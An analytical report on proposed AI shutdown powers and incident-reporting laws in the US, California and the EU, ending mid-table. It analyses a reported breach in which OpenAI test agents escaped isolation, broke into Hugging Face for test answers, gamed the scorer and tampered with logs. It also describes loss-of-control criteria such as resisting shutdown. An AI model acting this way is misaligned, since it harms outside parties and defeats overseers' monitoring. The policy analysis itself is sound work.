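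Both bills also contain fixed lines, because an official can use the power only against companies and models the law covers. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its regulators could raise that number but never lower it. As training becomes more efficient, models as capable as those covered today will fall below that line, and the Secretary will have no emergency power over them, however dangerous they are.

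The kill switch bill instead covers models whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As prices fall, $100 million buys more operations, so the compute threshold rises automatically. But Homeland Security must also update the definition every year and can move the threshold in either direction, which fits the case for discretion better than the automatic rise does.

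Under the FRONTIER Act, a Homeland Security order lasts until it expires, the Secretary lifts it, or a court sets it aside. A first, provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them. Each order also covers copies that the company has fine-tuned or compressed and, in most cases, later models trained largely on the banned model's outputs, so a company can't escape the order by renaming the model.

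The fines in both bills would be too small to make a large company obey. Defying a shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day under the kill switch bill and $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act. Tech Times UK put Anthropic's revenue in October at a rate of $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. A model that accounted for a quarter of that would bring in roughly $45 million a day, more than twice the larger fine. Both bills therefore also let the government seek a court order, and the FRONTIER Act adds up to ten years in prison for willful violations.

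The European Commission already has a similar power under Article 93 of the AI Act. It may ask a provider to reduce a model's risks if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about them. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article doesn't require the same evidence for this stronger measure, though any request must still be "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies to models on the market, so it doesn't clearly cover one that a company trains and uses only internally.

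Britain has no equivalent, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British AI regulation. Two of the others are the lack of a legal right of access to models and the lack of controls on training and internal use. Without access to a model, officials have to rely on its developer for the evidence they would need to stop it.

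### How wide the power should be

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act limit the power to cases of imminent catastrophe. Both set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. California's recommendations would let the state cap recursive self-improvement as well as order an emergency shutdown, and the governor's announcement does not limit the use of the cap to emergencies.

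In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organizations also asked the Senate for a wider federal role (ARI, 2026). They argue that voluntary agreements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and that the government should set binding safety standards. Under such standards, a regulator could hold a company to account long before any emergency.

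People who want a narrow power can point out that a shutdown could disrupt hospitals, banks and other companies that depend on the model. Even the kill switch bill would require Homeland Security to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. They can also argue that officials with a wide power will use it on smaller matters, such as a chatbot that embarrasses a politician. Companies would then have a reason to share as little as possible with the government, because any test result might become grounds for an order.

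Supporters of a wide power would reply that waiting until a danger is imminent is sometimes too late. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and no later order can get them back. A power to block release, like the one in the Senate draft, would have to apply before the danger was imminent in any ordinary sense.

A narrow condition also blocks cheap responses along with expensive ones. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary impose a small restriction, such as cutting off one group of users, only after finding the same imminent catastrophic risk that would justify a complete suspension. With $1 billion at stake, a $100 million shutdown is worthwhile only above a 9% chance of danger, but a $5 million restriction is worthwhile above about 0.5%. If the Secretary waits for 9% in both cases, the public goes without the smaller restriction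 when the chance is between 0.5% and 9%, even though it would be worthwhile.

That is a good reason to let the condition vary with the response, as the kill switch bill does by requiring an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It is a weaker reason to make it easier to shut a model down completely.

The casualty figure in Anthropic's draft drew the most criticism. Tech Times UK reported that critics called the draft autocratic and accused it of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. Tom's Hardware made a similar point in its headline, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

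Part of this criticism misreads the figure, which describes a foreseeable harm, so the government could act before 50 people die. Anthropic also did not invent the figure, which had been in SB 53 since 2025 and in the FRONTIER Act since July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, had already pointed out that the parts of the FRONTIER Act "with actual teeth" apply only at that level.

But the figure excludes some serious dangers. A model with a 30% chance of killing 40 people is outside the definition, although the expected number of deaths is 12. The FRONTIER Act also counts only harm from a "single incident". If a model helped 60 people each commit a separate murder, no single incident would come near the figure. A lower figure, such as the kill switch bill's 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, would reduce the first problem. The second would remain at almost any figure unless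 the law counted related incidents together.

The word "imminent" may exclude less than it seems to. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present even if the harm is a year away, so a determined Secretary could read the condition broadly. A company would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree.

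### Abuse and reluctance

The federal government has already used a discretionary power to take leading models offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call, Anthropic said the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month.

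The libertarian Cato Institute described the order as the first use of an old legal tool in this way, based on an "obscure, unclear, and debatable evaluation" of the alleged weakness. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded from the episode that a federal framework is needed to govern the most capable models. The two positions are compatible. Congress had written no emergency power for AI, so Commerce used one designed for something else, which did not require the department to explain its evidence to the public.

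The episode is fair evidence that an authority can act quickly and will act against a large American company. It also suggests that such an authority can do more than it meant to. An administration could use the same tool to punish a company it disliked, or threaten to, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a pretext from a real concern.

To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act requires a written finding with reasons and requires each order to be sent to Congress within three days. The Secretary must also publish final orders, but not provisional ones. A 45-day restriction on a model used only inside a company might therefore go unnoticed outside Congress.

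The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft reportedly contains a similar clause, and after June the company had an obvious reason to want one. The clause is weaker than it looks because it applies only when the government gives that risk as its reason. An official could avoid the procedure by saying that the order was about foreign access to American technology.

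Requiring more people to agree protects better against abuse but makes inaction more likely. Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators have to identify the risk, the Commerce Department has to take it up, and a judge has to agree. If each of the three independently recognized 80% of real dangers, all three would agree on only 51% of them. If each independently endorsed 20% of false alarms, fewer than 1% would get through. The Security Council's veto is an extreme example of this tradeoff.

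A single Secretary may hesitate too. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, and an order against a leading developer would immediately anger its customers and investors. If the Secretary waits and nothing happens, hardly anyone will notice. Article 39 does not address this reluctance, because the Council never has to explain why it did not find a threat to the peace.

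The FRONTIER Act deals with part of the problem. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an outside verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The organization also has its own reason to report risks, because it can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. But the 72 hours start only when the organization reaches its conclusion, and the Secretary may then do nothing. Congress could require the Secretary to justify in writing any decision not to act on a referral.

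A state with its own power to stop a model could act when Washington did not. The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes this harder because it bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers to report incidents or submit to outside audits. It does not mention shutdown orders, so California might keep the power to stop a model but lose the information it needs to decide when to use that power. In November an updated version made the federal rules a minimum that states could add to, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers.

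### Free speech and orders made in advance

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech or publication in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, one of the six in the majority, would have allowed such an order only for a disclosure that would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

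A developer could argue that an order blocking a model's release is a prior restraint on software, on the model's output, or on both. The software argument has some support from *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption programs, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no one reads. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

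The government would have its strongest case in court when defending an order that restricts a model's actions. A company can't claim that a break-in is free speech just because a language model carried it out. An order that stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon is closer to traditional free speech cases. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The case suggests that a court might accept a restraint when the feared harm is enormous, but that the restraint may not last once the information is public.

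Procedure also matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case there. Anthropic's draft fits this rule well because the government has to persuade a judge before it can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act is more open to challenge because it generally keeps courts from reviewing an order during the provisional stage, though it allows constitutional claims.

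In the United States, the free-speech objection favors a narrow power with early access to a judge. It doesn't rule out emergency orders. A limit on the computing power a company may use for self-improvement research would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing a model, but California's lawyers would still have to explain how writing code for that research differs from writing the encryption code in *Junger*.

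### Danger without a named test

Bureau of AI objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment, with no specified evidence that would satisfy them. An official would have to decide under pressure what the terms mean. A company could not know in advance what to avoid, and a judge would have little to check the decision against.

Supporters can answer that the vagueness is deliberate, for the reasons the committee gave in 1945, and that officials can add detail later without asking the legislature. The FRONTIER Act allows for this. Before making a final finding, the Secretary must apply any published methods for assessing the danger and attach the results. But a Secretary who has published none avoids this work and gives the company less to attack in court, so the Secretary has a reason to leave the test vague. A deadline for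 publishing the methods would fix this.

The kill switch bill instead lists incidents and lets the Secretary choose the response, so the law could specify the evidence without committing anyone to a shutdown. Some of the incidents are fairly concrete, such as a model that interferes with an order to shut it down or gains unauthorized access to its own weights. Logs could show whether either had happened. The last item on the list, a "loss-of-control scenario", is much less precise. It includes any model that pursues an unintended goal outside testing, which could cover a coding assistant that rewrites the wrong file.

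## Reporting laws that wait for serious harm, and the Hugging Face breach that tested them

SB 53 requires only a short, confidential report after an incident, yet its trigger is much narrower than that of the AI Kill Switch Act, which could lead to a shutdown. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of a reportable incident, so companies will have to apply it in three states from 2027.

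### Why legislators set the bar high

AI models misbehave in small ways all the time. Arnold and Llerena note that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a communication channel they weren't supposed to have during the week of the Hugging Face breach. If every such episode required a report, one company could send the state more than a thousand in a week. The emergency office, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, would have to find the few that mattered. The office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which fits this concern.

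A company can usually tell whether somebody has been hurt, but it is much harder to tell whether a model deceived anyone or just found a strange way to finish its task. Because penalties can reach $1 million, companies can fairly expect to know in advance what they must report.

A low reporting threshold could also discourage testing. Companies that test their models thoroughly find more problems, so a duty to report every problem would fall mainly on them. Arnold and Llerena, who want broader reporting, accept part of this argument. They warn that if companies have to report only what their risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them badly.

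Smaller companies would feel the cost most, as OpenAI argued in a 2025 letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom for fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). SB 53's incident-reporting duty applies to every developer above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue.

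Legislators may also have accepted the high bar to get a law passed at all. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions to opponents in the successor bill, SB 53. Besides limiting some incident categories to actual harm, legislators dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

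These are good reasons not to make every misbehaving model reportable, but much weaker reasons to wait for an injury. Legislators could spare officials a flood of trivial reports by letting companies combine minor incidents into one periodic summary, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. The reporting threshold was so high that, when the law passed, no frontier company had had an incident that would meet it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, called this "no secret" at the August hearing.

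### Four categories in three states

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
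4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

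The 50-casualty threshold does not apply to every category. A developer that loses control of a model has to file a report if one person breaks an arm as a result. But if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody is hurt, the first category does not apply. The theft would probably go unreported under this law, although it might be the most important AI security event of the year.

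The rule for emergencies has a similar gap. A developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that is interfering with a hospital's equipment, and no patient has been injured yet. The third category does not apply until someone is hurt, so the 24-hour deadline does not start unless the model's conduct fits the fourth category.

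New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four categories and 24-hour rule. They differ mainly in the ordinary deadline and what starts it.

| Law | In force | Ordinary deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
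| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (most provisions) | 72 hours | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

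The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, and the Illinois date comes from WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. California's was the only one of the three laws in force when the agents reached Hugging Face. Illinois's governor had signed SB 315 days earlier, on 6 July 2026.

Starting the deadline at "reasonable belief" is better than starting it at "discovering", because a company in New York can't put off its report by postponing a formal conclusion. But the company must still reasonably believe that every element of a category is present, so the shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside the definition.

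On all three reporting forms, the company must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. This is awkward for a company that is unsure, because it has to argue that its own model did something the law treats as dangerous. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that prompt reports would tell the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". But three of the four categories apply only after someone has been harmed, which is late for the authorities to learn about an emerging risk.

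### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU AI Act calls its category a "serious incident". Article 3 defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

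The definition sets no minimum number of casualties and no figure for damage.

Two separate sets of rules use this term. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls part of a power grid. Their providers report to national market surveillance authorities. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, including the models behind the leading chatbots. Their providers report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", with no deadline in days.

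The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers sign voluntarily, contains the numbers. Providers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but those that don't sign must demonstrate it in another way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
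|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the provider knows that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report can therefore be short and uncertain. The Code also doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which Zhang and colleagues expect will encourage companies to share information quickly.

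### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had turned off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks, so that it could find the upper limit of their ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

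An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In total, the agents obtained a limited amount of private data. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The public accounts mention no injuries.

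Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported the subpoena, and LAist reported the lawsuit.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
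| From 10 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own tests, a day after a security alert |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 10 August | A state official tells legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
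| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| By mid-November | California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

### Applying SB 53 to the breach

The first and third categories are easy to rule out because both require death or bodily injury. The third would not apply even if OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

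The breach partly fits the second category. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the damage was far less than $1 billion. Arguing that the category covers any harm from a risk of this kind, however small, would strain the text, because a risk of killing 50 people has not "materialized" if nobody has been hurt.

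The fourth category does not require an injury. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July before the fuller reports came out, found each of its elements uncertain.

*Deception.* They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers to pass its test. On another view, the agents used every available means to finish the task, and nothing public showed that they had tried to hide this. In late August, METR and Redwood found that agents had tried to trick the program that scored the test and to tamper with logs. Developers use logs to monitor their models, so faking them looks a lot like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. This element was doubtful in July but was probably met by the end of August.

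According to OpenAI, some agents also noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, but the attack went ahead. This makes it less likely that they had merely misunderstood the task. It is only weak evidence of deception, though, because an agent can knowingly break a rule without lying about it.

*The exception for evaluations.* SB 53 excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behavior is deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena thought the exception arguably did not apply. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading is better. If any evaluation qualified, a company could avoid reporting almost anything a model did before release by calling the work a test.

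The exception does protect deliberate tests for deception. If a company gives a model an incentive to lie to its supervisors and catches it lying, the company has found the behavior it was testing for. Requiring a report each time would discourage such tests.

*Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible damage somewhat, and stealing test answers is far from causing mass casualties. The law also doesn't specify the baseline for comparison, which could be the model's risk before the incident, the risk from other models, or the risk the developer had believed the model posed.

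The word "demonstrates" favors the last of these. An event can demonstrate that a danger is greater than people thought without increasing the danger, as a near miss between two aircraft can reveal a fault in air traffic control. On this reading, OpenAI's statements support reporting the breach. The company called it "unprecedented", wrote that abilities previously considered theoretical "do apply in real-world settings", and in August described the breach as a "warning shot". A company could still reply that it had learned about the risk of expensive break-ins, not about the risk of a $1 billion loss.

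A report is due only if all three elements are present. If a lawyer gave each element a 70% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that OpenAI had to report would be about one in three. On 10 August, the officials' conclusion was reasonable given the public facts. Sixteen days later, the evidence of faked logs made it considerably more plausible that the law covered the incident, and by then it was a close case. OpenAI had access to the logs throughout, so it could judge much better than the state whether its agents had deceived it.

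The New York and Illinois laws use the same words, so the result would be the same on the same facts. Their 72-hour deadline would matter only if the fourth category applied.

### Applying the EU rules

Article 73 does not apply because OpenAI was testing research agents on a hacking problem and had not put them on the market as a high-risk system.

Article 55 is more likely to apply because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but it is arguable whether the breach caused any of the Act's four kinds of harm. Nobody died, and Hugging Face, though important to AI developers, is hard to describe as critical infrastructure. The private data might involve EU privacy duties. The cost of investigating and repairing the servers might count as serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't say how large a loss must be to qualify.

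The Code of Practice is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, and a break-in that ran code on dozens of a company's servers fits that description well. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and its first report would have been due on 25 July, five days after it made the connection.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable in the EU but warn that future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI told the AI Office. When OpenAI made its disclosure in July, it faced no EU fine for staying silent, because the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August.

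The EU rules might have missed the incident if the internal research model had acted alone. The AI Act mainly governs models on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release this one, so the company could have argued that it owed no report. SB 53 does not have this gap, because it defines a frontier model by training compute alone and its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

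A developer that has not signed the Code could instead argue that, without the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches, a break-in isn't a serious incident unless it causes one of the four harms in the Act. Meta could make this argument because it declined to sign in 2025. It has since disclosed that its models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems.

California's law covers unreleased models but usually requires a report only after an injury. The EU's law requires reports for less serious harm but may not cover a model that its developer never releases.

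### What the dispute delayed

The dispute over SB 53 did not delay the first public account of OpenAI's role. Even if the breach had been a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, counting from the day it made the connection. It published its statement two weeks before that deadline, with far more detail than the state's form requires. KQED reported that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

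The table shows when each law would have required a report on the earlier warning signs if it had been in force and had covered what OpenAI knew at the time.

| Clock starts | California (15 days) | New York and Illinois (72 hours) | EU Code, cybersecurity breach (5 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, about when a team saw the first signs | 10 June | 29 May | 31 May |
| 5 July, OpenAI opens a security incident | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
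| 20 July, OpenAI makes the connection | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

A report about the signs in May would have reached any of these authorities at least a month before the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 July. A report about the events of 5 July would have arrived two days before the attack under a 72-hour rule, but ten days after it began under California's 15-day rule.

None of the four categories in the state laws clearly covers the earlier events. A broader law might not have helped much either, because a company can't report what its staff haven't passed on. OpenAI says the managers who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. A duty to report might have given staff who knew a reason to tell someone, but this is a guess.

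The lack of detail mattered more. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, outside experts were asking for more information. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that OpenAI should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Arnold and Llerena asked, among other things, how hard it had been to escape the test environment, how long detection took, and whether there had been earlier signs. A report under SB 53 would have answered few of these questions, but OpenAI's August report answered several, including whether there had been earlier signs.

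OpenAI set limits on the independent investigation. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the work but said it barely touched on the company's "organizational failures". Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records but received little.

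The attorney general did not need a critical safety incident to subpoena information that a company would rather not publish. The lawsuit, which alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, came almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure. The wording of SB 53 probably explains little of that delay, since an initial report would have given the attorney general less information than OpenAI's public statement did.

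Much of the practical response happened because OpenAI chose to disclose the incident. It restricted access to the research model, delayed some of its training runs and helped Hugging Face investigate. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models for events such as break-ins during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be needed anyway.

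In another incident, in May, autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI did not disclose its connection to the incident, and the public learned of it only months later, from Reuters. SB 53 covered neither this incident nor the Hugging Face breach, so what the public learned about each depended on OpenAI's choices and reporters' work. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment. Nobody could say whether the others had had no escapes or had not disclosed them.

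Companies may also notice that OpenAI, which disclosed the most, published a long account of its failures and then received a subpoena and a lawsuit. The present rules already expose companies that volunteer information to this treatment, while those that stay silent avoid it. Supporters of a high bar could fairly say that a broader duty would expose more companies. But a duty that applied to everyone would remove the advantage of staying silent, especially if it included the Code's rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

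### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. After the details came out, he told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have covered the breach, because the state could have triggered it in several ways.

The text of SB 1047 supports his argument. It required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. One was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and another was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The Hugging Face breach fits both, because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack a test, and they got past the controls that should have isolated them and attacked a real company.

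Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which the bill defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparably grave. This is much the same argument as the one over "materially increased catastrophic risk". But SB 1047 did not require proof of deception and had no exception for evaluations, so the company would have had one element to dispute instead of three.

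The bill would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Calvin thinks the audits could have helped prevent incidents like this one. That is possible, but the agents' message board appeared in May and the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so a yearly audit could easily have missed the problem.

Eight members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and Khanna said that regulation should be federal. Newsom gave another reason in his veto message, writing that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53, which he signed, has the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it is open to the same objection.

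Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, responded to the renewed criticism by saying that the question ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The legislature can amend the law, and in November Newsom also recommended emergency shutdown powers. But the annual review that the law sets up covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident, which officials relied on in August.

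## The case for triggers that come before harm

A developer may notice within hours that someone has stolen its model's weights, but it will probably never see what the thief does with them. If the thief uses the model a year later to attack a hospital abroad, doctors and local police will learn of the injuries but have no reason to suspect a stolen model. SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. In this case nobody could connect the injuries to the theft, so the developer would not know that it had to report.

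In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should respond before harm is confirmed if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and perhaps irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They see this last problem when a model gives someone expert help with a biological weapon, because the developer has the conversation, while any evidence of an attack would be with the police and intelligence services.

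One of their examples also shows that a trigger can apply before harm and still prove too high. They report that OpenAI closed a user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia.

Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53's reporting requirement depends on facts that only a report would produce. They would instead require a report of whatever is most likely to change what officials believe about the risk, such as an unexpected event or a security failure. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. This makes a large difference in doubtful cases. If each of the three disputed elements in the Hugging Face case had a 70% chance of being met, and all three were required, the chance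 that OpenAI had to report was about one in three. If either deception or increased risk had been enough alone, the same figures would give 91%.

They also expect the list of reportable events to change and want an agency to have the power to revise it. Once officials understand a kind of event well, another report of it teaches them little.

### Disease, radiation and computer failures at banks

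The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2005, combine a fixed list with a test for everything else. A country must always notify the World Health Organization of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials consider whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread internationally, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

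A country has to report a serious and unusual outbreak, such as a cluster of severe pneumonia that no known virus explains, even before a laboratory has identified the cause. Declaring a global health emergency is a separate decision.

The list isn't strictly a pre-harm trigger, because a single smallpox patient has already suffered harm. But the duty to report begins with the first case, before an epidemic. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to report every theft of a leading model's weights.

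Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It requires a country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency if radioactive material from an accident could affect another country, however severe the accident is at home. The seven-level severity scale came four years later, and governments use it to explain accidents to the public. A dispute over whether an accident is a level 4 or a level 5 therefore can't delay the notice.

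The border test would be less useful for AI because nearly every serious incident would pass it. Most nuclear incidents stay within one country, but a stolen model can reach the other side of the world in minutes, and companies sell access to their models almost everywhere.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial companies must report a computer failure as a "major" incident if it affects a critical service and meets set numerical thresholds. These include affecting more than 100,000 clients or 10% of the total, lasting more than 24 hours, affecting two or more EU countries, and causing more than €100,000 in losses. The loss threshold is roughly a ten-thousandth of the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

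DORA also requires companies to check each month whether smaller incidents from the previous six months had the same apparent cause and would together count as major. Suppose a faulty update causes four outages of a critical service, each affecting 30,000 different customers. Each outage is below the 100,000-customer threshold, but together they affect 120,000.

DORA's thresholds measure damage that has already happened, so they show how to set a trigger for small amounts of harm but not how to set one that comes before harm. The EU's broader cybersecurity directive, NIS2, is closer to a pre-harm trigger because it covers incidents that have caused or "could cause" severe disruption.

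### A flowchart for AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues borrow from all of these rules in a flowchart for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The flowchart uses eight criteria to reach one of three outcomes: the incident is escalated, and governments come together to act; it leads to an alert, used to share information or offer help; or it is discarded, with no international response.

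| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
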